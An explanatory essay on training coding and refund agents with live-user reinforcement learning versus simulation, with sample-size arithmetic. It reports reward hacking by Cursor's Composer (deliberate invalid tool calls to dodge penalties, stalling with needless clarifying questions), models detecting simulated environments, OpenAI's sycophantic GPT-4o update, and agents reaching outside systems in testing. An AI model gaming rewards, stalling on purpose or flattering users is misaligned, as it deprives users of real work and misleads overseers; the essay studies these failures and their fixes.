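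Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI agents, trains its Composer models first in simulation and then on live use. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the simulation. Each attempt at a coding task runs on its own virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer and can run a browser. A separate copy of Cursor's servers gives the model nearly the same tools as the product, and a proxy controls its access to the internet. Engineers can also save and copy a machine's state partway through a task.

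Even this careful simulation produced strange behaviour. During training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the command line instead of its other tools. The engineers watched for these habits and added rewards to discourage them. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then try tricks to earn more reward.

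The most difficult part to simulate is the user, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They therefore train on real users too, in a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor deploys a version of the model and collects billions of tokens (pieces of words or code) from its interactions with users.
2. A program converts the users' reactions into rewards. Keeping an edit, for example, is a good sign, and an annoyed follow-up message is a bad one.
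3. The update changes the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark built from real work by Cursor's own engineers.
5. If no score has dropped significantly, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data current. If it took a month, the model would learn from reactions to an older version that behaved quite differently. Jackson and colleagues say that old data would also make over-optimisation more likely.

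Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. It reports that the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent, but it published no baseline rates or margins of error. The method seems to have helped a little, though some of the fall in dissatisfied messages may be due to faster responses.

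The live loop also produced two exploits. The first involved tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of success. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

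The second exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid penalties for bad code by not writing any. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Asking questions is often useful, as CollabLLM showed, but this reward gave the model no incentive to stop. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

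### Do live users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulator, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. With real users, each exploit "becomes a bug report" because they want their work done and will complain if it isn't.

Their own examples support this only in part. The needless questions were presumably annoying, but the reward calculated from users' behaviour still favoured them. Engineers caught the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code. They also found the reasoning in code comments by watching the model's behaviour, in that case in simulation. Live use produced more evidence of a problem, but someone still had to look at a measure other than the reward.

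The researchers acknowledge that the argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. A customer who asks the refund agent where a parcel is and gets a made-up answer will probably complain within days, but a customer who gets a refund that the rules forbid won't complain. Similarly, a programmer may keep an edit for months before discovering a security flaw in it.

Users can reward behaviour that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping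 sycophancy in check.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

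The case shows that real users can approve of a harmful change both in the ratings used for training and in a live test. It doesn't show that ratings alone caused the problem, because several changes contributed, and this was not a continuous loop like Cursor's. Wider use exposed the problem within days, so Jackson and colleagues are right that real use can reveal what earlier tests miss. But the release began on a Thursday, and the full rollback began the following Monday. In those four days, a five-hour cycle could have trained and deployed about 19 more versions, each rewarded for pleasing people.

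A live loop is therefore safest when the reward and the check measure different things. The shop could reward its agent for satisfied customers and have clerks audit a random sample of refunds against the rules. It could also ask customers how satisfied they are again after a month, when a flattering conversation matters less to them than whether the problem stayed solved.

### What live learning costs

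Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks notes in the interview with Cassano that a live user gives the model only one attempt at a task. Group relative policy optimisation can't learn from a single attempt, because it works by comparing several attempts at the same task. Live training therefore needs another estimate of how well the task could be expected to go, or an agent that happens to serve a cheerful customer will be rewarded for the customer's mood.

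Even a real improvement can be hard to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of the refund agent's conversations end in a complaint, and a new version cuts that rate by 3.13 per cent, to 9.69 per cent. The shop would need about 145,000 conversations with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Cursor may have enough users for this, but few shops have enough customers.

Longer tasks delay the feedback. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. They think this feedback will be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. But it will be harder to tell which of several hundred actions led to the result. Some outcomes take much longer to appear. If a customer's bank reverses a payment after 30 days, a loop that updates the model every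 five hours will have produced 144 newer versions by then.

Live training also uses people's private information. Refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes reasons for a return that a customer would not want repeated. The shop can delete a conversation from its database but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. Training only on conversations from customers who consent reduces this problem, though those customers may differ from the rest.

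Above all, the system makes its mistakes on real people. Cassano says a model has to be good before live training can start, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. The shop could limit the damage by sending the agent only 1 per cent of its cases and having clerks approve large refunds. But if the clerks block every unusual refund, the agent will never learn how customers respond to one.

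Training in simulation can still cause real harm if the simulation is not properly sealed off. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories reached real outside systems during tests or training.

### How many real trials does a simulated result need?

Developers who don't want to train on live users can still use a small number of real trials to check a simulated score. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run each of n real trials again in simulation under matching conditions, then add many simulated trials that have no real counterpart. The estimate of real performance is

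(average simulated score) + (average of real score minus simulated score in the n pairs)

The second part corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose the refund shop takes 100 real cases and recreates each one with a simulated customer. The agent settles 70 of the real cases and 80 of the simulated ones, so the correction is −10 percentage points. If it settles 82 per cent of 10,000 further simulated cases, its estimated real success rate is 72 per cent.

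This is more precise than using the 100 real cases alone only if the pairs agree often enough. The real cases alone would give a standard error of 4.6 points. If the simulator is wrong in 10 cases, all of them real failures that it scored as successes, the standard error falls to 3.0 points, about what 230 real cases would give without a simulator. If it is wrong in 20 cases, with 15 false successes and 5 false failures, the standard error is 4.4 points, almost the same as without the simulator.

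The savings for robots were modest too. Badithela and colleagues took a robot that had learned to pick up a toy tomato and tested it on about 120 objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method saved just over 25 per cent of the real trials. In a test of a more general robot model, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20 per cent. But when they left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulator no longer helped. It could predict that the robot would struggle from that position, but not how well it would do from the others. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for delicate robot tasks.

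A developer could decide on the number of real trials as follows:

1. Choose the margin of error, m, that the decision requires. A shop that will launch its agent only if it settles at least 65 per cent of cases doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 80 or 82.
2. Draw real cases at random from the work the agent will do, including the awkward ones. Recreate each case in the simulator and score both versions by the same standard.
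3. Run about 50 pairs as a pilot and calculate the variance, v, of the real score minus the simulated one. If v is no smaller than the variance of the real scores, ignore the simulator and use that variance instead.
4. Plan for about n = v × (1.96/m)² real trials. For a margin of 5 points, the simulator with 10 errors in 100 has v = 0.09 and needs about 140 trials. Without a simulator, v is 0.21 and the shop needs about 320.
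5. Treat rare, serious mistakes separately. If n real trials contain no such mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The shop would need about 3,000 trials without a refund to the wrong person to be confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 go wrong.
6. If the simulator will choose between versions, check whether it ranks them correctly.

A simulator can get every score wrong and still rank versions of a system correctly. Badithela and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated rankings of robot policies matched real ones well. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes a similar claim about the company's own simulator. But *VLaRL* (2026) reports that real and simulated results did not always follow the same trend. One robot model was much better at stacking cups in reality than in simulation, and training a correction in the simulator helped it only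 slightly.

Suppose the shop has four versions of its refund agent, including A and B from the opening example of how a loop can choose the wrong policy. The shop tries each version on 100 real cases.

| Version | Simulated success (%) | Real success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 85 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 74 |
| D | 70 | 62 |

Four versions make six pairs. The simulated and real rankings agree on four of them and disagree on A against B and A against C. A common measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, subtracts the disagreements from the agreements and divides by the number of pairs. Here it is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. (Even perfect agreement would be limited evidence, because four versions fall into the right order by chance one time in 24.)

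The shop shouldn't reject the simulator's choice yet. B's 10-point lead over A has a standard error of about 6 points, so luck could explain it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the shop needs about 290 cases for each version. It runs 300 new cases with each, and again A settles 70 per cent and B 80 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for B's lead is now 3 to 17 points.

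The shop should launch B. It can still use the simulator to discard versions as weak as D, but it should test versions on real customers when they are close in quality. If it trains B further in the simulator, it has to repeat the check, because the new training may favour behaviour that only simulated customers reward.
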